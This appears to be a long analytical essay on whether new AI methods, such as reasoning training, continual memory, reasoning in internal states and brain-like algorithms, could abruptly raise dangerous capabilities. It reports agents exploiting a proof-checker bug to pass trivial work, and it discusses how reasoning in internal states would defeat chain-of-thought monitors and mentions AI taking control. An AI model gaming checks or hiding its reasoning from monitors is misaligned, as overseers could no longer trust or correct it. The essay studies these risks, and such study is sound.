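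Progress also stayed faster afterwards, at about 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight possible curves predicted later models' results on four measures of capability. On three measures, the best fit for predicting later models was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

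Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the record doesn't prove there was a sudden step. The best estimate for when the trend changed is April 2024 for the index, five months before o1-preview came out, and October 2024 for METR's time horizons. Either the statistical method can't date the change precisely, or something else had already started to speed progress up.

### How much was due to the method?

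Extra training compute explains little of o1's lead. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 much more pretraining than GPT-4o but no reasoning training, and it scored five points lower than o1, which came out two months earlier. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 scored 150, about 13 points above GPT-4.5.

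Some of the gain comes from computation at the time of answering. Ho and Berg studied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without an extended chain of thought, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. On that assumption, the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, so a 10× gain would be roughly 3× from each. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because reasoning training made long thinking worthwhile. Goemans and colleagues note that extra thinking did little for earlier models.

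Better data and ordinary refinement probably also contributed. In the open project OLMoE Instruct, the developers raised the model's average score on their post-training tests from 35 to 48 with almost no change to pretraining. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares this work to a Formula 1 team keeping the same chassis and engine all season while improving everything around them. OpenAI may have made similar refinements between GPT-4o and o1, and outsiders would count them as part of the gain from reasoning.

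DeepSeek ran a cleaner test. Its researchers applied the loop to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been through pretraining, without showing it any worked examples. In a January 2025 paper, they reported that its success rate on 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The base model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from reinforcement learning and the answers it encouraged. However, the test used competition maths, where the method should work best.

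The gain is harder to measure for the finished DeepSeek-R1. Comparing it with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chatbot built on the same base, would understate the gain, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier R1. V3 therefore already had some of the benefit of reasoning.

### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that R1's reasoning training took about 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, worth $294,000 at rental prices. That is about 5% of the chip-hours in the final training run of V3, the base model for R1. These figures exclude salaries and failed experiments, and DeepSeek could spend so little only because it already had a strong base model.

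R1 came out on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. It scored higher than o1-preview on the index, but three points lower than the full o1. OpenAI had hidden o1-preview's raw chains of thought and kept the training method secret, but competitors knew from its announcement that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have also trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

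### Did the new method make models dangerous?

OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium for chemical and biological risk, which was one level below High at the time. It first treated a system as High in biology on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May, releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that they were needed.

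Much else changed in those ten months. OpenAI said that for o3 it had increased both reinforcement learning compute and thinking time about tenfold. Ho and Berg consider it very possible that o3 was also built on a newer base model, GPT-4.1. ChatGPT agent added a scaffold with a web browser and a command line. OpenAI also rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so it judged the two systems by slightly different rules.

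Over the same period, the best score on the index rose from 135.2 to 148.7, about what the new pace of 15 points a year would produce in eleven months. The High rating thus came nearly a year after the invention, following fast but fairly steady progress. Even then, the laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 found no sign that they helped novices complete the work. The delay was longer in hacking, where 19 months passed between o1-preview and the first AISI report of a model taking over a whole simulated company network.

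This counts against the most sudden version of the claim, but o1's history is better evidence of how large such a jump can be than of how much warning would come before the next one. GPT-4o was far below any dangerous level when OpenAI added reasoning to it. A gain of the same size today would start from a much higher level, now that a single model generation can be enough to solve AISI's hardest range.

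### The limits of reasoning training

The loop can only strengthen successes that already happen. If every attempt at a question fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. In 16 attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 81% chance of getting at least one right answer, while a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance. Forethought reports that reasoning training barely works below a certain scale and that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

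DeepSeek saw this when it ran the loop on a smaller model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, which then solved 47% of the AIME problems. The same model solved 72.6% after DeepSeek trained it on R1's written solutions instead. Reasoning training therefore needed years of progress in pretraining first, and could not have turned GPT-2 into o1. The same may be true of whatever method comes next.

Reasoning training also didn't stay cheap. If it costs 5% as much as pretraining, as it did for R1, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total bill by less than half. Another tenfold increase would make it five times as expensive as pretraining. The returns seem to have shrunk as well. The step from GPT-4o to o1 added about 12 points. OpenAI's tenfold increase for o3 came with a further 4.5 points, and a newer base model may account for some of that. A new method can produce quick gains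 while its budget is small, but further gains require large investments.

The gains have also been uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Models with reasoning training were barely better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose by more than five percentage points, which suggests that reasoning skill carries over to many tasks. But most benchmarks have short, checkable answers, so this sample favours reasoning training.

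Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that focus heavily on maths and programming, but not on a fourth, WeirdML, which also tests programming. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not concentrated on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

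Longer and less familiar tasks remain difficult. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models struggle to get better with experience on EBR-bench, a test that uses a complex board game. *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work in November, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's index. High scores on checkable problems evidently don't guarantee competence at ordinary office work.

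For dangerous abilities, the uneven gains matter more than the average. Hacking suits reasoning training very well because a computer can automatically check whether an attack on a test network has worked. Finding out whether a laboratory procedure works can take weeks of physical experiments. This may partly explain why models have advanced so much faster in hacking than in biology, and better reasoning training would probably widen the gap unless developers found a quick way to check biological work.

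## Which missing abilities might a further advance supply?

Lasting memory is the missing ability most likely to make current models much more dangerous. Developers can already add weak forms of it to a finished model. Stronger forms store new experience in the weights, but researchers have mostly tested these on small models, which tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Reasoning in internal states instead of text would mainly make models harder to monitor. A better grasp of the physical world would matter more for laboratory work than for hacking. Some people in the industry think no invention is missing and only practical work remains.

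*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, gives a fairly neutral list of what current models lack. It reports a relatively broad consensus that today's methods, which end with frozen weights, can't reach human-level AGI. The list includes continual learning, nearly unlimited context and reliable decisions in settings that respond to the model's actions. The paper calls these "evolutions" because many researchers are already working on them with frontier-scale models. "Paradigm shifts", such as a completely new architecture, are much harder to predict. The researchers think today's methods may develop fairly smoothly, perhaps more by adding components than by replacing them. But the paper is about AGI and superintelligence, so an item on its list could be essential for AGI and still add little to the danger of a hacking agent.

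### Continual learning and memory

A deployed model works from its context, which is the text currently available to it. If the context holds a million tokens and an agent reads and writes 100 tokens a second, the context fills up in less than three hours. The scaffold must then summarise the record, which loses details, or move parts of it into files that the model can search. Files work well for facts such as a password, but less well for skills, which are hard to write down. A note also helps only if something in the context prompts the model to look for it.

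Herd bases his argument for memory on how people overcome their weaknesses. Someone in a new job makes mistakes, remembers them and improves, whatever the job is. People also learn slowly, through experience, to plan and to notice when they are stuck. A model that learned this way might fill its gaps one after another, including gaps its developers never noticed, so adding memory could supply many other missing abilities. Herd thinks this requires only improvements to existing memory systems. He hopes that limited versions will cause some alarm before good ones arrive, but he thinks the interval could be just a few months.

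The simplest recent systems do not change the model's weights. In ReasoningBank, which Google researchers described in 2025, an agent judges whether it completed a task, writes down a general lesson from the success or failure, and looks up relevant lessons before its next task. On WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 40.5% to 48.8%. This gain is useful but small compared with what Herd has in mind.

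SEAL, a 2025 system from MIT, changes a language model's weights by training it on study material it wrote itself. The model reads a passage and writes material such as a list of the passage's implications. A program fine-tunes the model on this material, then tests it with questions about the passage without showing the passage again. Through reinforcement learning, the model learns to write the kinds of material that led to better answers. A model with 7 billion weights answered 47% of the questions correctly this way, compared with about 33% when it was fine-tuned on the passage alone. It scored about 46% when fine-tuned on material written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

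SEAL also got worse at earlier passages as it learned later ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights support many skills, so an adjustment that helps one can spoil another. In 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty for changing important weights. Training then minimises

*L*(θ) = *L*ₙₑᵥᵥ(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

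where *L*ₙₑᵥᵥ is the error on the new task, θᵢ\* is the value of weight *i* after the old training, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old skills depend on that weight. The developer chooses λ. A high value protects old skills but leaves less room to learn new ones.

A more recent method causes much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a small model new facts and then retested it on older questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small add-on to the network. It fell by 11% when the researchers updated only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts. This method requires a model built with such slots.

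Google's Nested Learning, also from 2025, changes the architecture too. In an ordinary deployed model, the context changes with every token while the weights stay fixed. The experimental Hope model adds parts that update at intermediate speeds, so that new information can pass gradually into longer-lasting memory. Hope did somewhat better on language tests than ordinary transformers of the same size, but the models compared had at most about 1.3 billion weights.

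Preventing forgetting may be easier than getting good feedback. A system that learns from its work needs feedback on which attempts went well. SEAL had questions with known answers, but ReasoningBank relies on the model's own judgement, so it can store a false lesson. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If the agents had been learning continually, the trick could have become a lasting habit.

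Herd's argument is therefore strongest for work with fast, clear feedback, such as hacking. An agent with lasting memory could study one company's network for weeks and learn from every failed attempt. Its copies could also pool their experience, in some designs by averaging their weight adjustments. A thousand copies working for a day would gather almost three years of experience between them, though much of it would be repetitive. Feedback is slower in biology, where a model would have to wait for people or robots to run experiments and report the results.

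In the March 2026 commentary *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the author bets that AI could take control of the planet now if it had permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for building more AI. The author concedes that this might be wrong. Better memory would help only with the first condition, and the other two require a lot of physical construction.

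### Reasoning without words

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes two algorithmic breakthroughs at a fictional AI company. One is "neuralese", in which a model reasons and stores memories as lists of numbers that people can't read.

A transformer already represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, which passes up through the network's layers. At the top, the model picks one token to write and starts again from the bottom. Later tokens can use some of the intermediate results through attention, but a conclusion from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model wrote. Neuralese would instead send the whole list back to the bottom layer.

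A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A list of 8,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 128,000 bits, more than 7,000 times as much. A model would use only part of this capacity, and *AI 2027* suggests a gain of over 1,000 times. But more information per step doesn't make the reasoning proportionally better, since many steps produce little that needs passing on.

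Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tested the idea in late 2024 with a system called Coconut. They started with GPT-2 and trained it on problems with written solutions, gradually replacing the written steps with internal ones. On a logic test that required searching through many possible paths, Coconut got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for the same model with a written chain of thought. An internal state can represent several paths at once, while a written sentence usually describes only one. On school maths problems, however, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning.

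Other researchers have trained larger models that run some of their layers repeatedly before writing each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built one with 3.5 billion weights in early 2025. ByteDance's Ouro, from later that year, has up to 2.6 billion weights, and its developers reported that it matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion. Both still write their answers one token at a time, so only part of their reasoning is hidden. Both are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

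In August 2026, the company Pathway described BDH-CQ, which reasons in lists of numbers and was designed partly around how connections between brain cells change during learning. Its researchers tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that, by the company's own comparison, BDH-CQ costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. Success on short puzzles is weak evidence about how the method would handle a long hacking or research task.

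No leading developer is publicly known to have built a frontier model that reasons mainly in internal states. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still writes a chain of thought, which testers have used to monitor it. But developers keep most details of their architectures secret, so outsiders can't rule out that some frontier models already repeat a few layers.

Training time is one reason to expect slow adoption. Internal thoughts don't exist until the model produces them, so it has to compute them in order instead of processing a whole text in parallel. This brings back part of the disadvantage that made LSTMs slow to train.

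The main safety problem with neuralese is that developers would lose a readable record of the model's reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, but only 60% when it saw just the actions. Neuralese could therefore help a model act against its developer without being noticed, even if it made the model no more capable. It would add less danger if written reasoning had already become unreliable, as some of the results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest.

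### Turning slow thinking into skill

The other breakthrough in *AI 2027* is a much better version of iterated distillation and amplification. A developer first amplifies a model by letting it think for a long time or by running many copies on the same problem. The developer then distils the results by training a new model to produce equally good answers quickly. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model.

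AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind system, learned chess and Go in roughly this way. Its neural network suggested promising moves, a search program examined them, and the network learned from the results. Genewein and colleagues think a similar loop could supply training data for language models as good human-written text runs out. Developers already do some of this when they train models on the best answers from reasoning training.

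The loop worked for AlphaZero because the rules settle the result of every finished game. No such rules settle the quality of essays, business decisions or biological research plans, so a language model could learn to produce answers that merely look good. *AI 2027* therefore imagines, in part, a breakthrough in judging work. It would matter most for dangerous abilities that currently improve slowly because they are hard to check. For hacking, where automatic checks exist, much of the benefit may already have arrived.

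### World models and planning

A world model predicts what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models lack good ones because they learn mostly from text, which leaves out much of what people and animals know about the physical world. He also argues that they cannot plan reliably, because small errors compound over a long answer as they do over the steps of a cyberattack. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, a 1,000-token answer stays on course 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer less than 0.005% of the time.

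The arithmetic of compounding errors is right, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning training teaches recent models to notice mistakes and go back. GPT-6.2 Astra finished AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs, and the median run took more than 15 hours. It could not have done this if one token in a thousand had been an error it couldn't recover from.

LeCun's alternative is a system that predicts the consequences of its actions in a simplified internal description of the world. Meta tested this approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then added less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, so that the system could learn what the arm's movements did. To plan, it converts the current camera image into an internal state *s* and a picture of the goal into *g*, then looks for the actions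 *a*₁ … *a*ₖ that minimise

‖*P*(*s*, *a*₁ … *a*ₖ) − *g*‖

where *P* predicts the resulting state. It tries many sequences, refines the best ones, carries out the first action and then plans again. Robots in unfamiliar laboratories picked up and placed new objects in 65–80% of attempts. This is impressive with so little robot data, but far from the skill that most laboratory work requires.

Genewein and colleagues describe another weakness in how language models learn to act. Suppose a doctor chooses a drug after seeing a test result, but the record leaves out the result. A model trained on such records might choose the drug at random and then treat its own choice as evidence that the test was positive. More records of the same kind would not fix this. The model has to learn from the consequences of its own actions, as in reinforcement learning.

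They also give a theoretical reason to think language models could get much further. An idealised agent called AIXI combines the best possible prediction with planning, and in their theory, it is the upper limit of general intelligence. Pretraining a large model on many kinds of data roughly approximates AIXI's prediction, so adding planning might in principle be enough for a general agent. But AIXI is impossible to compute, and they say such arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

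If LeCun is right, language models may never become competent at unfamiliar physical work. That would be some reassurance about biological weapons, where laboratory skill matters, but little about hacking, which an agent can do by reading text and typing commands. A successor with good world models might still be built, and it might be more dangerous because it could do the physical work. LeCun expects developers to be able to build safety limits into the objectives of such systems, but nobody has tested this on a system anywhere near that capable.

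### The case that no invention is missing

In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued that models no longer lack intelligence. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation". By plumbing he meant the infrastructure around a model. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that he considers the scientific and technical problems of improving AI capabilities "likely solved".

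Wang dates the change to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest problems on the AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students. According to Raj's summary in *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), Wang reasoned that these problems required more intellectual ability than most engineers and business professionals need in their everyday work. He concluded that if models still failed at that work, they must have lacked something else, such as context or practical knowledge. Developers spent the next two years supplying what was missing, and models became good at coding, hacking and general office tasks.

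His newest evidence is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with an unreleased version of Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge chose a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

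Computers have confirmed the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a program can check step by step. The next day, the two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Other tools confirmed that the statement matched the library's definition of the hypothesis, so Alpöge had not proved something easier by mistake. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines had also passed independent checks by 27 November.

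Mathematicians are taking longer to accept the proof. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no person yet fully understood the proof. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still describes the work as awaiting verification, which is true of peer review but not of the computer checks. It is reasonable to treat the hypothesis as proved.

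The proof strongly supports Wang's claim about mathematical reasoning. It is weaker evidence for his wider claim, because a program can check every step in Lean, and models have improved fastest where such checks exist. During the same ten days, a physicist working with GPT-6 Astra posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity. No program can certify that theory in the same way, and physicists still dispute it. In Epoch AI's November test of its own staff's work, no model met the standard expected of an employee, which is also some evidence against Wang's wider claim. He could reply that the models failed because they lacked know-how, but the result doesn't show whether that was the reason.

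*35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (August 2025) takes a position between Wang's and Herd's. Its author thinks something is missing, because AI still can't do many things, but finds it hard to say what. Memory, judgement and insight are all debatable candidates. The author also wonders whether the remaining progress will come from moments of insight or from long, hard work, after which nobody will be able to identify the key ideas.

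Wang and Herd may partly be describing the same gap, since employees pick up know-how on the job and a model with good continual learning could do the same. They differ on how developers will supply that know-how. Progress should be fairly steady and visible if companies have to buy data and build training tasks for one field after another, but many abilities could improve at about the same time if a model can learn each field for itself. Wang's view makes danger seem closer, because no discovery is needed, but gives less reason to expect a sudden jump.

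Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, suspects that models trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. A model trained only on knowledge from before Newton, however much of it there was, would probably not arrive at general relativity. Mathematicians may eventually be able to test this idea on the Riemann proof, once they understand it well enough to tell whether it contains new concepts. Even if Lerchner is right, the limit for a single system would be at roughly human level, and a system could cause mass-casualty harm with concepts that people already have.

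### What developers could add to an existing model

An advance that works on finished models could spread through existing products within weeks, while one that needs new pretraining would have to wait for the next large run. Some candidates come in more than one form:

| Candidate | Can developers add it to a trained model? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Written notes and lessons | Yes, through the scaffold, with no training | Modest gains so far |
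| Learning by changing the weights | Yes, through repeated fine-tuning | Forgetting and unreliable feedback |
| Built-in memory, as in Hope | Probably only with a new model or extensive retraining | Little evidence at large scale |
| Reasoning in internal states | Yes in small models, with further training | Slow training and worse results on some tasks |
| Repeated distillation and amplification | Yes, as a form of post-training | Judging answers that no program can check |
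| World models for physical tasks | Partly, as a separate system that the model can call | Limited physical skill |
| Know-how in a particular field | Yes, through data, post-training and better tools | Each field takes separate work |

Coconut shows that further training can teach an existing model to reason internally, at least at the size of GPT-2. In late 2025, Sean McLeish and colleagues converted ordinary pretrained models of around a billion weights into models that repeat some of their layers. Nobody has published a similar conversion of a frontier model. Converting one might take much less compute than training a new model from scratch, but engineers would have to adapt the software that trains and runs the model.

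A world model could be a separate system, such as V-JEPA 2, that a language model calls for physical problems, much as models now call a calculator. LeCun thinks the world model has to be at the centre of the system, which would require a new architecture and a large training run of its own.

Better memory could change an existing model faster than the other candidates could. An improved system for saving and rereading notes could be a software update. Learning by updating the weights would take more work, because a company would have to store and run different weights for different users, or decide which users' experiences to combine in one shared model. But the model could then keep gaining skills between releases, and each update could take a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining. The danger would depend partly on what work people gave the model and how long they let it continue.

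## Could a different learning algorithm need far less computing power?

The human brain is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't require as much computation as today's largest training runs. A more efficient algorithm might need around 1,000 times less, though plausible estimates run from about 10 to almost 100,000 times less. But nobody knows how to build one, and the most alarming part of the argument, that such an algorithm could go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, is mostly guesswork. If that happened, current language models would be at most research tools, and the danger would come from the systems that replaced them.

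### Byrnes's argument

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to make brain-like AI safe, sets out the case in *Foom & Doom 1*. It has five steps:

1. A powerful general learning algorithm already exists in the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain.
2. The algorithm is fairly simple, because the genome has to specify it.
3. Language models don't have it, and more training, tools or scaffolds won't give it to them.
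4. Once someone finds it, about one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch.
5. Only 0 to 30 person-years of work might then separate a version that hardly anyone has noticed from superintelligence.

The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, which Byrnes thinks start out with random connections and learn from experience. Evolution did not change much between chimpanzees and people. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets without further changes to the human design, though none of these has much to do with survival on the savannah. In his view, this suggests a general method of learning rather than a collection of special skills.

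He says he won't defend in the essay his claim about the gaming card or his belief that language models can't get there. The one reason he gives for doubting them is that they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, so they should struggle to go far beyond what people already know.

Byrnes is also guessing when he gives the figure of 0 to 30 person-years of research ("I dunno, maybe"), but he offers several arguments for it. A system that doesn't imitate people has to reach human understanding from nothing, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go, and Byrnes expects whatever gets it that far to take it further. He can't think of a bottleneck that would let a system do impressive things and then hold it back for years. If developers did get stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the same progress takes millions of person-years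 of research. Byrnes thinks the new method would go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run.

Some commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* doubt that the cortex uses an undiscovered learning algorithm. One cites Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist by background, who has written that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another, who had built models of a deeper part of the brain, thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does. If so, human-level AI might be a language model with some parts added, and Byrnes's argument would become the missing piece version.

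Even if the cortex runs an unknown algorithm, that is not evidence of when anyone will find it. Byrnes notes that researchers have dozens of contradictory theories about the cortex's layers, and that simulations based on them are toys. He replies that simple ideas sometimes arrive late even when they would have been profitable, and gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. A late discovery is therefore possible, but his estimate that this one will take 5 to 25 years is only a guess.

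### How much computation does a brain do?

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the answer. The method he takes most seriously starts from the brain's synapses, the junctions between its cells. Perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross them each second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce each signal's effect. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He also warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

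These rates are for running a brain, not training one. But people learn as they live, so multiplying the rate by the length of a childhood gives a rough figure for training. At 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 18 years comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* uses the same figure for a human lifetime, and estimated that this much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. The largest published estimate for training an AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,700 times the childhood figure.

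That ratio depends almost entirely on the brain's assumed rate:

| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Total over 18 years (FLOP) | Largest training run, relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6 × 10²¹ | 90,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10²² | 9,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 900 times as much |
| 10¹⁶ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 90 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 9 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 6 × 10²⁹ | About a thousandth as much |

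If software improves 3× a year, developers would close a 9-fold gap in about two years and a 90,000-fold gap in about ten, without any new paradigm.

Byrnes's guess is near the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $13,000 at the commenter's prices. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed would finish in about three weeks, close to the couple of weeks he expects such training runs to take.

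The single gaming card is a less exact description. Byrnes defends it in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which is mostly about running a finished system. He gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming card from January 2023 could run such a system, assuming that people or the AI itself had already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient. His example, Nvidia's RTX 4090, does about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary operations a second. Training with 2 × 10²² FLOP would take it more than seven years, or less if the training could use lower-precision arithmetic. Byrnes thinks training on one card might take many months and expects researchers to use something like ten H100s.

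Memory could be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Carlsmith points out that a machine also has to store the data it needs and retrieve it quickly. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so storing even one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, and an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. A brain-like system would fit on the card only if most of the information in the synapses were unnecessary, or if a program could store it thousands of times more compactly.

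### How much less data do people need?

People also learn from far less language than models do. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, though other writers put the total nearer a billion. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, between 10,000 and a million times as much.

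This comparison leaves out everything a child sees, hears and touches. In 2006, Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second to the brain. By the age of 12 that adds up to about 250 terabytes, three times the disk space of 40 trillion tokens of text. Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, so this extra data can't be what makes people smart. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in even less language than his 200 million words.

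Evolution might explain more of the gap. Patel accepts that it tuned the brain's learning process, but he thinks it can't have stored much knowledge, because the genome has only about 3 billion letters while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. He also points out that a trained model still needs examples from hundreds of experts to master a new office skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language.

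His argument about storage is convincing, but a small amount of inherited information can still be very valuable. Evolution may have supplied drives such as curiosity, along with wiring that makes certain things easy to learn, and developers would have to find substitutes for these. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find them, with every animal's life as one trial, and a count of the words one child hears leaves out all of that search.

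Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on prior knowledge when they learn a new task. Players finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but needed more than twenty when the researchers hid most of the visual cues to what objects were for. So a person picking up a new game is a poor comparison for a network that starts from random numbers, though the experiment doesn't separate inborn knowledge from what the players had learned in childhood.

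Larger models need less data, so the brain's size could also help. Patel assumes that a frontier model has around 5 trillion weights, a twentieth of the number of synapses in a brain. In the scaling law for prediction error described earlier, an infinitely large model would eliminate the size term, *A*/*N*ᵅ, and leave the data term, *B*/*D*ᵝ. A developer who had previously divided compute between size and data in the best way could then reach the same error with less data, by a factor of

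(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the values DeepMind published for Chinchilla, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. If the law still holds so far outside the range where DeepMind tested it, size alone would leave a factor of more than 1,000 in the gap unexplained. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. That supports Byrnes's claim that a better algorithm exists, but not yet his claim that it would need little computing power to run.

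### Less data need not mean less computation

An online discussion shows why. It was started by Nathan Helm-Burger, who wrote that AI researchers, including AI systems, could still find ways to train models far more efficiently, with less data and less compute. A supporter pointed out that a person takes in about a billion tokens while growing up. A critic answered that a method that learned from so little data might still need an enormous amount of computation, perhaps so much that a developer could get an equally good AI researcher by using the same amount on an ordinary language model. In that case the new method wouldn't bring danger any closer, because developers are not yet short of data.

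The supporter conceded the logic but still thought less data would probably mean less compute. Helm-Burger said his evidence was in a two-hour lecture that he gives only to people he trusts not to spread it, since it might help someone build dangerous AI. He offered to bet on his view instead.

The record so far favours the critic. The developers of two systems reduced the data they needed by using more computation. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, but it played about 5 million games against itself. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, beat the average human score on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play. It did this by learning a model of each game, using the model to try out moves in advance and training repeatedly on its past experience.

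A few methods save both data and computing power. In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained a language model on artificial grid patterns before showing it any text, and it then learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern more ambitiously suggests training extremely large networks on small, carefully filtered datasets, adjusting the weights much more at each step than developers normally do. He thinks this could give networks human-like efficiency in both data and compute. If he were right, developers could get much of what Byrnes expects without understanding the cortex.

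The critic's point is less of a problem for Byrnes than for Helm-Burger's supporter, because Byrnes has said that his low estimate comes mainly from how much computation he thinks the brain does, and only partly from how little data it needs. His estimate therefore depends mainly on figures like Carlsmith's. But the lifetime figure leaves out the computation needed to find the algorithm, which for the brain took the whole of evolution. When one commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* asked why the estimate should be closer to one lifetime than to evolution, another replied that both deserve some weight, but evolution less because it was so inefficient. That seems reasonable, though the answer depends heavily on judgement.

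### Would weaker versions give warning?

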